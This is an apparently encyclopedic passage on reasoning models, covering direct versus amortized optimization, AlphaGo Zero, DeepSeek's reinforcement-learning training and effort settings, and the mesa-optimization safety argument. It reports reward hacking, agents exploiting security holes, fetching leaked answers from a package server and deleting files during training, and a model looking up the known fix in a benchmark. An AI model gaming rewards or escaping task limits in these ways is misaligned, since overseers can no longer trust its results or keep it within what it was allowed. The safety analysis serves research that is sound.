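# Reasoning models and the return of optimization to run time

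## Optimizing before deployment and optimizing during use

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Earlier chatbots usually began their answer with the first token they wrote, a token being roughly a short word or part of one. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens first. This moves part of the work of finding a good answer from training to run time, when people use the finished model.

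Two drivers crossing a city show how optimizing in advance differs from optimizing during use. One has driven a taxi there for twenty years and knows which way to turn at each corner without thinking about it. The other arrived yesterday and has a map. He picks out a few possible routes, adds up the distances, drops the ones that run through the centre at rush hour and takes the shortest of the rest. They may well end up on the same streets, but the taxi driver learned her route through twenty years of wrong turns and now follows it with almost no thought, while the visitor did no work in advance and has to plan every trip. They also go wrong in different ways. If a bridge closed this morning and the map shows it, the visitor plans around it, while the taxi driver follows her habits to the barrier. If the map is bad, the taxi driver finds the better route.

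The taxi driver's habits amount to a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in a situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the actions are the possible next tokens. The visitor uses search, which means he generates candidates, evaluates them, and keeps, drops or revises them. He also has a policy, even though he uses a map to choose his actions, because a policy describes only what someone does in each situation, not how they decide.

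### Direct and amortized optimization

The terms "direct" and "amortized" come from Bayesian statistics. Beren Millidge applied them to AI safety in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation*, first published on his blog in September 2022, because he expected the two kinds of system to differ in how safe they are. As he defines it, direct optimization means computing a good response to each new situation when it arises, for instance by comparing options against a reward function. Amortized optimization happens beforehand, when a learning procedure uses a dataset of solved problems to fit a function that maps problems to solutions. Each new problem then requires only one evaluation of that function.

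Amortizing computation means spreading it over all the later cases that the function will handle. This can save a lot of time. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the example of a small image model whose training requires solving 1,024 optimization problems at every step. Solving them from scratch takes 8 seconds, while a learned function predicts solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Over millions of steps, this shortens training from a month to a few hours.

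In symbols, direct optimization solves

$$y^{\star}(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y; x)$$

In words: for the case *x* at hand, look among the possible answers *y* for one that makes the cost *f* as low as possible. For the visitor, *x* is the pair of addresses and the state of the streets, *y* is a route and *f* is the travel time. Millidge writes out a statistical instance, in which the task is to infer an unknown quantity θ from a data point *x*:

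$$\theta^{\star}_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(\theta; x)\,\|\,p(x, \theta)\,\big]$$

Here *p* is the probability model of the data and the unknown together, *q* is an approximate answer in the form of a probability distribution, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* lies from its target. The best *q* is the closest one. (Strictly, as one reader of the post pointed out, the minimization runs over the adjustable settings of *q* and not over θ itself.)

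Amortized optimization minimizes something else:

$$\phi^{\star} = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(\theta^{\star}, f_{\phi}(x))\,\big]$$

The dataset *D* holds cases *x* paired with their solutions θ\*. The function *f* with subscript φ, usually a neural network, predicts a solution from *x*, and the loss 𝓛 measures how bad the prediction is. Training looks for the parameters φ that minimize the average loss. At run time the system applies the trained function to the new *x*, with no further minimization. Millidge's original blog version has argmax in both formulas, which taken literally would select the worst approximation and the least accurate function. The later version on the forum LessWrong has argmin, as here.

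Millidge illustrates the difference by imagining unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would then find the best answer. An amortized optimizer would become a perfect statistical summary of the solutions in its dataset, so its answers would be mediocre wherever those solutions are. A reader of the post objected that this depends on how the computing power is used. If it is used to produce more and better examples, the dataset can eventually contain whatever a direct optimizer would have found. The objection is sound, and chess gives an idea of how far this method can go.

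In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds rating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion ratings and took 8,864 days of computing time, or about 24 years. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the ratings. The network never looks ahead, yet it reached an Elo rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster strength. (A player with a 200-point lead on the Elo scale wins about three games in four.) Memorization cannot explain this result, since almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. The network was still weaker than the version of Stockfish that had supplied the ratings, scoring 2,299 to Stockfish's 2,711 in a tournament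 among programs.

This network also falls slightly short of the amortized extreme, because the program still makes a very shallow comparison of options at run time. It has the network rate each of the thirty or so legal moves, then plays the one with the highest rating. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks that output a move directly, without this comparison. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it never uses the objective after training, and semi-amortized if it does. A semi-amortized model typically uses the objective over several rounds. It might start from a learned first guess and improve it step by step, checking the objective each time. Fully amortized models work best where solutions are predictable and cases do not vary too widely.

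Other fields make much the same distinction under other names. Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish "decision-time planning" from "background planning". *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares the two in settings that demand fast responses. Psychologists distinguish model-based from model-free behaviour, and Millidge cites evidence that people do both. They act out of habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and they plan when it is new and they have the energy.

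### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines the best program for a machine without favouring either programs that optimize during use or programs that don't. A perfectly rational chess player would always make the best move, but a program that is sure to find that move eventually may, in the paper's illustration, take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian therefore looked for the best program instead of the best move. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs that it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ the environments it may meet, each with its probability. A bounded-optimal program is then $l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$, where $V$ is the program's expected score on that machine in those environments. The designer or a training procedure carries out this maximization,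 and the resulting program need not maximize anything. Some agents may contain an explicit statement of what they are to achieve, Russell and Subramanian write, "but this is by no means required". One of their theorems covers a mail-sorting machine that has to route each letter by a fixed deadline, and whose designer can choose from a stock of ready-made decision procedures. The best program runs the one procedure with the highest expected quality among those that finish in time, which may be a single pass through a neural network if the deadline is tight, or a search if it is looser.

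### AlphaGo Zero

The board game Go has too many lines of play for any machine to check them all, and the strongest Go programs combine optimization before deployment with optimization during use. AlphaGo Zero, the clearest example, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, whereas its predecessors first learned from thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017).

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network with two outputs. Given a board position *s*, one pass through the network produces a policy **p**, which is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and a number *v* that estimates the current player's chances of winning.

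The program could simply play the move with the highest probability. Instead it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move *a* for which *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*) is largest. *Q* is the average estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus for exploring:

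$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* counts how often the simulations have tried it, and the constant in front sets how much the program explores. A move therefore gets a large bonus if the network rates it likely and the simulations have rarely tried it. As visits increase, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mainly on the averages *Q*. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position once, and the program updates the averages of all the moves on the path that led there. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 such simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then chose its move based on the visit counts.

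So far this is direct optimization with a good first guess. The amortized part comes from what happens to the visit counts afterwards. They yield a new list of move probabilities, **π**, which usually favours much stronger moves than **p** does, and training pulls the network towards it. The loss to minimize is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert \phi \rVert^2$$

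where *z* is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The squared term penalizes a wrong forecast of the winner. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The last one keeps the parameters φ small, to prevent overfitting. After each round of training the search has a better network to start from, so the same 1,600 simulations find better moves, and those moves become the next lesson. The dataset improves along with the function that learns from it, which is just what the objection to Millidge's thought experiment required.

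The largest version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. Silver and colleagues then entered both the full program and its network alone in a tournament with five seconds per move. The network alone played its most probable move without looking ahead and scored 3,055 Elo, while the full program scored 5,185. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000, though nobody has played enough games to check. With a single pass per move, the network still came close to matching AlphaGo Fan, which scored 3,144 in the same tournament. AlphaGo Fan had beaten the European champion in 2015 using a tree search on 176 graphics processors.

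Search also helps in chess, though by less. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero, a later program in the same family, and Leela Chess Zero, which builds on AlphaZero. They ran each program with only its move probabilities, with only its position estimates, and with a search of 400 simulations. To choose a move using position estimates, the program compares the positions that the legal moves lead to, so the middle column of the table shows the results of looking one move ahead.

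| Program | Move probabilities only | Position estimates only | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not tested | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The Go ratings come from a different tournament and cannot be compared with the chess ratings. Within each row, however, the program is the same, and it plays better when it compares more options at run time. Training also contributes to this difference, because the search uses the network at every step. Similarly, the bare network's strength comes from search as well as amortization. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, learned its moves from searches run over millions of games.

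### Chatbots before late 2024

The chatbots of this period used a trained network without tree search. Developers trained a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then adjusted it to give answers people would like. During use, the model computed probabilities for the next token, and the software drew a token from them, added it to the text and repeated the process. The model used no more computation per token on a hard question than on an easy one.

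One of Millidge's readers found the same contrast between two ways of using a reward model, a network that scores answers for quality. Developers can train the chatbot until a single attempt tends to score well, which is amortized optimization. Or they can leave the chatbot unchanged, have it write many answers to each question, and show the user only the best-scoring one. This is direct optimization, and it takes more computation for each question. Chatbot developers relied overwhelmingly on training. Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, describes the resulting imbalance in *RL for LLMs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides from 2026: training costs had grown rapidly, while a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny. He had seen something similar in poker, where research groups competed for years by building ever larger models. In 2015 his own group's program still lost to four professionals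 over 80,000 hands, and he later turned to planning during play.

There were partial exceptions. In 2022 researchers found that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This helps because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can build on earlier results. Millidge counted such prompting as "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". It was basic because the model typically wrote one line of reasoning from start to finish without comparing it with any other. Majority voting added some comparison by having the model answer the same question many times and choosing the most common answer. Brown notes that this raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, but the gains levelled off before 100 samples. Because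 voting selects for agreement, it also fails when the model seldom reaches the correct answer. Both methods added computation to a model that had already been trained. For the most part, the training of these chatbots had never rewarded a chain of thought for ending in the right answer.

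## How reasoning models are trained and what they do with a question

Reasoning models are trained with a reward that earlier chatbots lacked. Developers start with a language model that already predicts text well. They give it problems whose results a program can check, let it write a chain of thought and an answer, and adjust it so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. A correct result receives a reward of 1 and an incorrect one receives 0. The chain of thought itself is not rewarded, as Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026).

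### The training loop

One round of training goes like this:

1. The current model attempts the same question several times. The attempts differ because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities.
2. The checking program gives each attempt a reward.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for that question.
4. It then changes the model's parameters, also called weights, so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more probable and the tokens in worse ones less probable.

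The next round uses new questions and the updated model.

Step 3 has a simple formula in group relative policy optimization, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its model R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, define the advantage of attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward and std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose the model tries a question four times and gets it right only the first time. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73. Each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

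A success gets more weight when it is rare. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. If only one succeeds, it has an advantage of about 3.87, while each of the 15 failures has about −0.26. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model can already solve some of the time.

The advantages then enter the quantity that training maximizes:

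$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

The ratio ρ is the probability the updated model gives to an attempt, divided by the probability the model gave that attempt when it wrote it. Raising ρ increases the objective if the advantage is positive, and lowering ρ does so if it is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ beyond a set range in one update. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest model every 400 steps.

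An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, compares the result with the forecast of a second network, which estimates from a partial response how much reward will follow. Guo and colleagues dropped that network because it is usually about as large as the model itself and because reward is nearly impossible to predict partway through a long chain of thought, where the model may later contradict what it has written so far. They used the group's average instead, which takes little computation.

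All the tokens of an attempt share one advantage. If the model makes a mistake on its third line, corrects it on the tenth and ends with the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Scoring each step separately would avoid this, and DeepSeek tried it. According to *Why We Think* (2025), a review of the field, the method failed because it is hard to define what makes an intermediate step correct. Step scores also gave the model more ways to reward hack, or earn reward without doing what the developers intended.

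### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning for the model's abilities but does not describe the algorithm, the training tasks or the rewards. It includes a plot in which accuracy rises smoothly with more training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary that the model generated. Its reasons included competitive advantage and being able to monitor the hidden text for signs of manipulation.

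Four months later, DeepSeek published a paper describing a method for training a reasoning model. *Nature* printed a version of it in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential" in the field.

DeepSeek's paper describes R1-Zero, a preliminary model trained without first being shown any worked examples. In a short template, DeepSeek told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the response followed this format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. It took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors, and DeepSeek puts the cost at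 $202,000, not counting the base model.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nothing in the reward favoured length, but its responses also grew steadily longer, probably because longer attempts more often ended in a correct answer. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, so Guo and colleagues go a little too far in attributing the growth in length entirely to the model's own adaptation.

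The content of the responses changed as well. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. Longer responses contain more of most words, so this increase alone is weak evidence of a change in content. The timing of "wait" is stronger evidence. The word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek had not taught the model to reconsider its work in this way, but the model may not have learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. The base model's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

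R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly lowered performance. A further round of fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning covered general tasks such as writing. No program can check the results of those tasks, so a reward model scored the answers. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 steps because longer training on them led to reward hacking. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, little more than R1-Zero, but it was far better at following instructions.

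### Training in 2026

R1 could not use tools, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. By September 2026, DeepSeek's training focused on such work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model with downloadable weights, describes no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all of the gains in this phase to better tasks and environments.

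A task now consists of a problem, an environment to work in and a system that checks the result. AI agents build many of these tasks from public code repositories and records of real work. One agent picks a starting point in a project and designs the assignment, another sets up the software and tests, several more attempt the assignment, and another checks the outcome for errors. The training loop is the same as for a mathematics problem, except that an attempt may include hundreds of commands and their results.

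Checkable rewards are still open to abuse. During training, DeepSeek's agents frequently tried to get around the task, for instance by exploiting known security holes or obtaining leaked answers from a server that supplied software packages. They also deleted critical files, sometimes by accident. DeepSeek tightened the restrictions on the isolated machines where the agents work, and it counts an attempt as failed if the agent crashes its environment.

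### One question, token by token

Suppose someone asks DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Like earlier chatbots, the model writes its response one token at a time, using all the text so far as input. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) describe this as "repeated next-token prediction" in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*.

The chain of thought might start by counting 50 multiples of 2, 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, for a total of 103, which can't be right because there are only 100 numbers. That total is now part of the input for every later token, and training has made the model likely to follow such a result by noting that it counted some numbers more than once. It can then subtract the 32 overlaps (16 multiples of 6, 10 of 10 and 6 of 15) and add back the 3 multiples of 30, which it has subtracted once too often. That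 gives 74 numbers to exclude, leaving 26. A marker ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer with all of this text as input, including the wrong total. A later section discusses whether this process amounts to search.

The weights stay the same throughout. Only the text and a cache of intermediate results grow, and the cache saves the network from processing earlier tokens again. If the model finds a shortcut for one user, it won't help the next user unless the developer later trains on the text.

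The computation needed to answer a question depends mostly on how much the model writes. *Why We Think* estimates that each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash activates 16 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 32 billion operations. A direct answer of 50 tokens would take 1.6 trillion operations, and the same answer after 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 160 trillion. In this model, each token takes only a quarter more computation when the text is a million tokens long than when it is 4,000 tokens long.

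Unlike earlier chatbots, reasoning models learn to write more when a problem is hard. Guo and colleagues found that R1 used fewer than 100 tokens of reasoning to add 1 and 1, fewer than 7,000 on easy competition problems from 2024, and more than 18,000 on the hardest ones.

### How effort settings work

Users can also influence how long a model reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, come in three sizes, each with about five or six effort settings, according to Raschka. DeepSeek has published how it trains a setting of this kind. It places a line in front of the question that states the requested effort as a number *b* between 1 and 100. During reinforcement learning the model attempts each question at several effort levels, and the reward includes a deduction for length:

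$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0 \exp\left(-\frac{b - b_{\min}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, *L* is a reference length, and *C* caps the deduction. The factor *k*(*b*) sets the penalty for each token. It is highest at the lowest effort level and falls exponentially as the effort level rises, at a rate that τ controls.

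Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, minus 0.05 points per 1,000 tokens at low effort or 0.005 at high effort. The model solves a problem twice at each level, once in 2,000 tokens and once in 6,000. At low effort the two attempts score 0.90 and 0.70, a clear advantage for the shorter one. At high effort they score 0.99 and 0.97, and the difference hardly matters compared with getting the answer right. DeepSeek compares attempts only with others at the same effort level, so the model learns that a higher effort number in the prompt should make longer reasoning more likely.

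Users of DeepSeek's service choose between low, high and max, which set the number to 50, 75 and 100. All three settings use the same weights. Values not used in training also work and produce reasoning of intermediate length.

On tasks that take many steps, the effort setting affects what a model does as well as how long it reasons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the settings of eight models. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, the average number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at extra high. On tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, it took about twice as many steps to check its work at the highest. Some of the extra effort went into finding shortcuts. In one benchmark, the correct fix was still in the project's history, and Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks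 at low effort and 75.0% at extra high.

More effort usually raises scores, but in *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical mechanisms, it lowered a Gemini model's score while raising a Sol model's. In *LOLPlay* (2026), where models play a video game in real time, none of the three models tested completed more tasks at high effort than at low.

### Four ways to spend run-time computation

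Reasoning for longer is one of four ways to use more computation on a task. Each combines what the model has learned with what people or software impose on it.

| Way of spending computation | Learned in training | Imposed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| One longer chain of thought | When to check, back up, change method or stop | The requested effort and the maximum length |
| Several parallel attempts | How to make each attempt, and sometimes how to score it | The number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them |
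| Search run by outside code | How to propose steps, and often how to score them | Which partial solutions to extend and which to drop |
| Tool calls and subagents | Which tool to use, what to delegate and when to finish | The available tools, the program that runs them and any time limit |

Later steps in a single chain can use earlier ones, including failed ones, while parallel attempts cannot use each other's work. On the 2024 AIME, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 reached 79.8% with one attempt per problem. But a single chain can get stuck on a wrong idea, and then a fresh start helps. With 64 attempts per problem, a majority vote raised R1's score to 86.7%, and at least one attempt was right on 90.0% of the problems.

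Better selection can recover more of these correct answers. OpenAI raised o1's score on the same exam from 74% to 83% by taking a vote among 64 attempts, and to 93% by ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem, a version of o1 wrote many more candidate programs than it could submit. OpenAI chose among them using the public test cases, tests that the model had written, and a learned scoring function. The chosen programs earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions picked at random.

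In a search, outside code intervenes before the model has finished its attempts. In beam search, for example, the program keeps a handful of partial solutions, has the model extend each by a step, scores the results and drops the weakest before continuing. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero chooses its moves. DeepSeek tried AlphaGo Zero's own method, Monte Carlo tree search, without success. A language model has vastly more possible continuations than a Go player has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a network to judge unfinished reasoning accurately enough to guide the search. R1 has no search program around it, so it makes any comparison of alternatives in the text it writes.

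Tool use brings in information the model could not have produced by reasoning alone. The model writes a request, such as a command to run tests. A program, often called a harness or scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. Tool calls can also replace some of the reasoning in the chain of thought. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off and at low effort, on tasks it could solve at either setting. With reasoning off, the model made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4 and cost more than four times as much.

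Some systems divide the work among several copies of a model. The Ultra setting of GPT-5.6 uses four subagents to speed up a task. In DeepSeek's team mode, a lead agent can create teammates, give them assignments and exchange messages with them while they all edit the same files. The harness provides these functions, but DeepSeek also trained the model to use them. The reward combined success at the task with a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for the time taken by the longest chain of steps that had to happen in sequence. This encouraged agents to do independent work in parallel instead of waiting for each other. In a preliminary test with a limit of eight hours per attempt, teams succeeded in 30.0% of attempts at large programming tasks, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. The limit applied to elapsed time, so a team could use more computation than a single agent.

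## The view that optimization has returned to the deployed system

All four ways of spending run-time computation make the finished system do work that training had mostly done in advance for earlier chatbots. Some safety researchers see this as a step backwards. Their older warnings were about machines that plan, because a program that compares many actions and takes the highest-scoring one will also consider actions its designers never thought of, so a small error in its objective can do great harm. Chatbots seemed less exposed because they relied on learned responses. On this view, reasoning models bring the danger back, and their training may produce systems that optimize for goals nobody chose.

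### Learned optimizers

The theory behind this view is five years older than o1. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when training would produce a model that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on how a system works, regardless of its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for a way to do that, as its designer did.

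Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and there are two objectives. The training objective (the paper's term is "base objective") is the standard by which training selects a network. The learned objective, or mesa-objective, is the standard by which that network selects its own outputs. Developers write only the training objective, so the learned one can be anything that happened to produce good results in training.

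Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. An agent that plans routes to doors and an agent that plans routes to red things will earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will plan a good route to the wrong place. An agent without any search might fail there too, but it would be more likely to get lost. The worry about mesa-optimizers is that their competence may carry over to new situations when the intended goal does not. This worry assumes that search gives a system a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues think that assumption is reasonable, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

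### How training and run time divide the work

The main reason the paper gives for expecting mesa-optimizers is the variety of tasks. A taxi driver who works in one city can reasonably spend twenty years learning habits that suit it. If every fare took her to a new city, she would do better to spend those years learning to read maps.

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities, so picking the best of 1,024 options takes ten bits. Let *P* be the total optimization that training can supply, and *N* the number of distinct task instances, each of which needs its own policy. The trained system applies *x* bits of optimization to each instance at run time, and *f*(*x*) is the optimization training needs to build a system that can do this.

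Training then has *P* − *f*(*x*) bits left for tuning the system's learned responses. It has to spread them over all *N* instances, so each instance gets (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N*. The run-time bits all go to the instance at hand. If training settles on the *x* that gives each instance the most optimization in total, the result is

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad P - f(x) \ge 0$$

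Raising *x* by one bit takes about *f*′(*x*) bits of tuning, a loss of *f*′(*x*)/*N* for each instance. The extra bit is worthwhile as long as this loss is below 1. The best *x* is therefore where *f*′(*x*) = *N*, unless the budget *P* runs out first.

The paper gives no numbers. If, for example, *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², the condition becomes 2*x* = *N*, or *x* = *N*/2, and the budget runs out at *x* = 100.

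| Instances (*N*) | Run-time bits (*x*) | Training spent on the optimizer (*x*²) | Training bits per instance | Total per instance | Total with no run-time optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, a learned optimizer adds a quarter of one percent, which is too little to matter. With 1,000, the formula *N*/2 gives 500 bits, which would require 250,000 and exceed the limit. All of the training therefore goes into the optimizer, as it does whenever *N* is 200 or more, and each of the 1,000 instances gets ten times as much optimization as learned responses alone could supply. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly suggested that keeping AI systems to narrow tasks would make mesa-optimizers less likely, but chatbot developers built single systems for nearly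 everything.

Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy, and some of its assumptions are questionable. They also posted this part of the paper on LessWrong, as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where one reader objected to the assumption that each instance needs a completely distinct policy. OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single way of predicting text. If the 1,000 instances in the table fall into ten families whose members can share a policy, the training budget is divided by ten instead of 1,000, and the best *x* drops from 100 to 5. The objection is serious for language models because so much of what they learn is useful across tasks.

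The model also assumes that the cost *f*(*x*) does not depend on the environment, but a good search procedure usually exploits the structure of its problems. For example, finding the longest path through a network is easy if the links run one way and never form a loop, but very hard in general. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that the cost varies, but expected it to vary less than the amount of optimization that different environments require.

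The assumption that a run-time bit is worth as much as a bit from training is perhaps more doubtful. It holds only if the system can tell what its options are, what they would lead to and how good those outcomes would be. AlphaZero knew the exact rules of its games. The systems that mastered the video games Dota and StarCraft did not use AlphaZero's approach, and relied on training for most of their optimization. A reasoning model is better placed than those systems when it can run tests or check a calculation, and worse placed when it has to guess how a negotiation will go.

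Finally, the formula treats training and run time as separate budgets, which they no longer are. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), argues that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. Once o1 has reached a correct answer, its developer can cut the dead ends out of the transcript and train the next model on what remains. Run-time work on one instance then adds to *P*, much as AlphaGo Zero's searches provided training data for its network. This makes run-time optimization more valuable to developers than the formula implies, but it also means that behavior one model finds through search may become habitual in the next.

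### Memory, running time and fixed depth

Even where a learned optimizer would improve performance, training has to be able to find one. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to help, because a system that can save intermediate results and return to them does not have to finish a search before its next output. They expected penalties on running time to have the opposite effect, because a system that has to answer quickly does better with useful rules built in during training than with a search procedure it has no time to run. They even conjectured that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

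In 2022, Millidge gave a related reason to doubt that language models contained powerful mesa-optimizers. Tree search needs many repetitions and many branches, but a language model chooses each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The computation also has no natural way to follow one branch and then return to another. Successive layers could each carry out one step of a procedure, so fixed depth limits internal search but doesn't rule it out. Millidge was unsure of this point and noted that better architectures could change it.

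Long chains of thought let a model do more sequential computation without a new architecture. In a network with 60 layers, the computation for one token is 60 layers deep. Over 5,000 tokens of reasoning, it can be 300,000 layers deep, because each token becomes input for the next. The text also serves as memory and allows a kind of branching, since the model can write down an idea, pursue it, give it up and return to an earlier one. Chatbots in 2022 also fed each token back as input, but their training did not reward them for making good use of this.

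Some of the restriction remains, because whatever the top layers compute can reach the bottom layers only through the choice of the next token, and one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits. A long search would therefore have to pass at least partly through the written text, which is one reason other researchers regard written reasoning as good for safety.

R1-Zero's training did not penalize length, but training for effort settings does, most heavily at low effort. If Hubinger and colleagues are right that penalizing running time discourages search, the same model should rely more on learned rules at low effort and more on search at high effort, provided it has learned to search.

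Their paper also predicts that a search built into the system by hand, like AlphaGo Zero's, leaves less for a learned optimizer to do. R1 has no such built-in search, so it must have learned any searching it does.

### Whether search is too inefficient to learn

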